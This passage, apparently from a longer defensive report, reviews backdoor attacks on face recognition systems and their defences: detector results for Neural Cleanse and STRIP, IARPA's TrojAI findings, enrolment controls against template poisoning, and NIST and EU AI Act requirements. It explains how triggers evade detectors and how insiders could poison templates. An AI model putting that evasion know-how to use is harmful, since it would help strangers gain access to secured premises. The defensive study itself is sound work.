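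Tests on faces show this weakness. Wenger and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse flagged 60% of the classifiers with a dot-sticker backdoor, 30% of those with white tape, 10% of those with sunglasses, and none with a bandana or either face tattoo. *FaceHack* (2020) reports a test on eight face models whose triggers were facial characteristics such as arched eyebrows. Neural Cleanse picked the wrong target for seven of them, so an operator who relied on its result would have tried to repair the model for the wrong person.

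Removing a backdoor is difficult even with the detector's help. Li and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to try to remove their backdoor, which was triggered by coloured light, from a PubFig classifier. The attack success rate fell but remained fairly high, and the classifier became less accurate for non-victims.

An open-set extractor has no list of identities to test one by one. Clean extractors also respond to FIBA's patterns, so finding a pattern that makes all faces match proves little unless it is much smaller than the pattern needed for clean models of the same design.

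The liveness check does have fixed labels, and Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting it with defences developed for classifiers, though they did not test any. Neural Cleanse would need changes first, because with only two labels, "live" and "spoof", the sizes of the two labels' trigger patterns are equally far from their median. Each label then scores 1/1.4826 = 0.67, however small one of the patterns is. The tester would have to compare the sizes with those from liveness checks known to be clean.

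### What a large detection programme found

In 2020, the US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI, a programme to detect backdoors (which it calls Trojans) in finished models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trigger reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. The main alternative was to look for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. This is much faster, but works best on small models and when the tester has a set of clean and backdoored models for comparison.

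False alarms remained a problem throughout. Clean models often learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can mistake a shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too. FIBA's patterns fit this description well. Whether a trigger was planted or learned naturally matters less to an operator than to an investigator, since either kind can let a stranger in.

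Many detectors were also sensitive to details such as how long a model had trained, which suggests that the teams had tuned them to each round of tests. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team.

Reese and colleagues describe complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved. Fine-tuning and other repairs can weaken it, but a defender cannot be certain that none of it remains. If an operator has a trustworthy older model, switching to it is therefore safer than repairing the suspect one.

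The programme covered image classification, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity. Its report does not list face recognition as a task, so the results are only indirect evidence for the open-set extractors that door systems use.

### Controls at enrolment

A template can be poisoned even when the model is clean, so an operator has to protect enrolment separately. The FIBA and UniID studies suggest several controls but did not measure how many attacks those controls would stop. The exception is automatic patch detection, for which the UniID study tried general-purpose detectors with little success.

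In supervised capture, a trained member of staff takes the photograph instead of accepting an uploaded one. This should stop conspicuous FIBA patterns, and capture is the only time anybody could see the UniID patch. Its effectiveness depends on how well staff are trained and whether they may refuse an enrolment. It doesn't protect against dishonesty by the employee taking the photograph, so a second person should approve records for people with wide access.

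The operator can also require people to remove masks, hats, sunglasses and stickers before the photograph. This takes little effort and would remove many of the triggers described so far. Makeup and tattoos are harder to deal with, and some people cannot remove a medical or religious covering. For them, a supervisor could inspect the covering, and the operator could require a PIN at login.

Comparing the new photograph with a passport picture can fail as a check. In the invented FIBA example, Ana's embedding is (1, 0, 0) with a bare face and (1, 0, 2) with the pattern. The similarity is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, which passes at a threshold of 0.35. A UniID record would probably pass too, because it stays close to the insider's own face.

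The operator should also compare each new template with all the existing ones. If two insiders enrol with the same pattern, the second template will match the first. The check can also expose a morph or a UniID record when one of the other people it is meant to match is already enrolled. It cannot find the first FIBA record, or a UniID record made for outsiders, because the database contains nothing for these to match. Running the same comparison whenever a template changes would help reveal a colleague who is gradually taking over somebody else's template.

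Comparing every pair of enrolled people produces false alarms. Among 1,000 people there are 499,500 pairs, and at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, about 50 of them would match by chance. A person could review 50 pairs, but a database of a million people would need a much stricter match threshold.

Finally, the operator can keep a log of who created, replaced or updated each template, when, and from which device. For automatic updates, the log should record which login supplied each sample. The log does not prevent an attack, but the operator can use it afterwards to inspect everything else that the same employee or device changed. If the operator also keeps earlier versions of each template, they can restore the last good one. The drawback is that they have to store and protect more biometric data for longer.

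All of these controls are based on reasoning about how the attacks work. Le Roux and colleagues leave detecting poisoned embeddings among enrolled records to future research.

### Checks on each incoming picture

STRIP, a detector that runs while the system is in use, blends each incoming picture with several clean pictures of other people and passes the blends to the classifier. With an ordinary face, the classifier's answer should change from one blend to the next. A strong trigger can remain visible in every blend, so the classifier keeps naming the target.

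Wenger and colleagues set STRIP to raise false alarms on 5% of clean pictures. It caught only 11% of pictures with the outlined tattoo, 21% with the filled-in tattoo, and 34% to 41% with the other objects. Real objects faded when STRIP blended the pictures, so the model's answers varied as they do for a clean face.

Many systems already check image quality, but these checks measure whether a face is suitable for recognition, not whether it carries a trigger. In Le Roux and colleagues' preliminary test, a quality checker accepted 90% of faces with a small patch, 79% with a FIBA-style pattern and 70% with a pattern over the whole face.

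Two checks described earlier suit open-set systems better because they work on embeddings. One is model pairing, which compares the output of two networks, and the other detects template updates that keep moving in one direction. Le Roux and colleagues suppose model pairing would also work against all-to-one backdoors, but they did not test this.

An attacker who knows which check the operator uses can design the backdoor to evade it, as the FIDA attack on face encoders showed. The evaluations of TrueBiometric and the 2022 noise method used existing attacks that were not designed to evade these defences. TrojAI largely left the study of triggers that adapt to a defence for future work.

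NIST reports the same problem with defences against adversarial examples, where one group defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. The group recommends testing every new defence this way, and the advice also applies to backdoor detectors. Without such a test, a high detection rate mainly shows that a detector works against attackers who don't know about it.

### What official tests and rules require

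NIST's face recognition evaluations measure accuracy, using metrics such as the FNMR at a fixed FMR, and do not include a search for triggers. A good result, like any other clean accuracy score, therefore cannot rule out a backdoor. NIST did help to test the detectors in TrojAI, a separate programme.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning treats backdoors separately from poisoning that damages a whole model. It describes a defence against whole-model poisoning that leaves out any training sample that makes the model less accurate. A backdoor sample may not lower accuracy, so this defence could easily miss it. The taxonomy also says that cryptographic records of where a dataset came from and whether it has changed can protect the data after cleaning. It is a guide to terms and methods, and does not set a test that products must pass.

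Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. Where appropriate, their security measures must prevent, detect and respond to attempts to poison the training data or pre-trained components, as well as to inputs designed to cause errors. Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions, but the article does not require a backdoor test or set a maximum attack success rate.

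These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, delayed them. The rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some biometric systems, now apply from 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to write technical standards, and a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. In practice, those standards may determine whether a provider has to search for triggers.

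Many biometric systems will fall outside Article 15. Annex III covers remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a wanted person, but excludes systems whose only purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Examples of such verification are unlocking a phone and checking Ana's face against the record for her badge. An operator who wants backdoor tests on a verification system would have to ask for them in the purchase contract.
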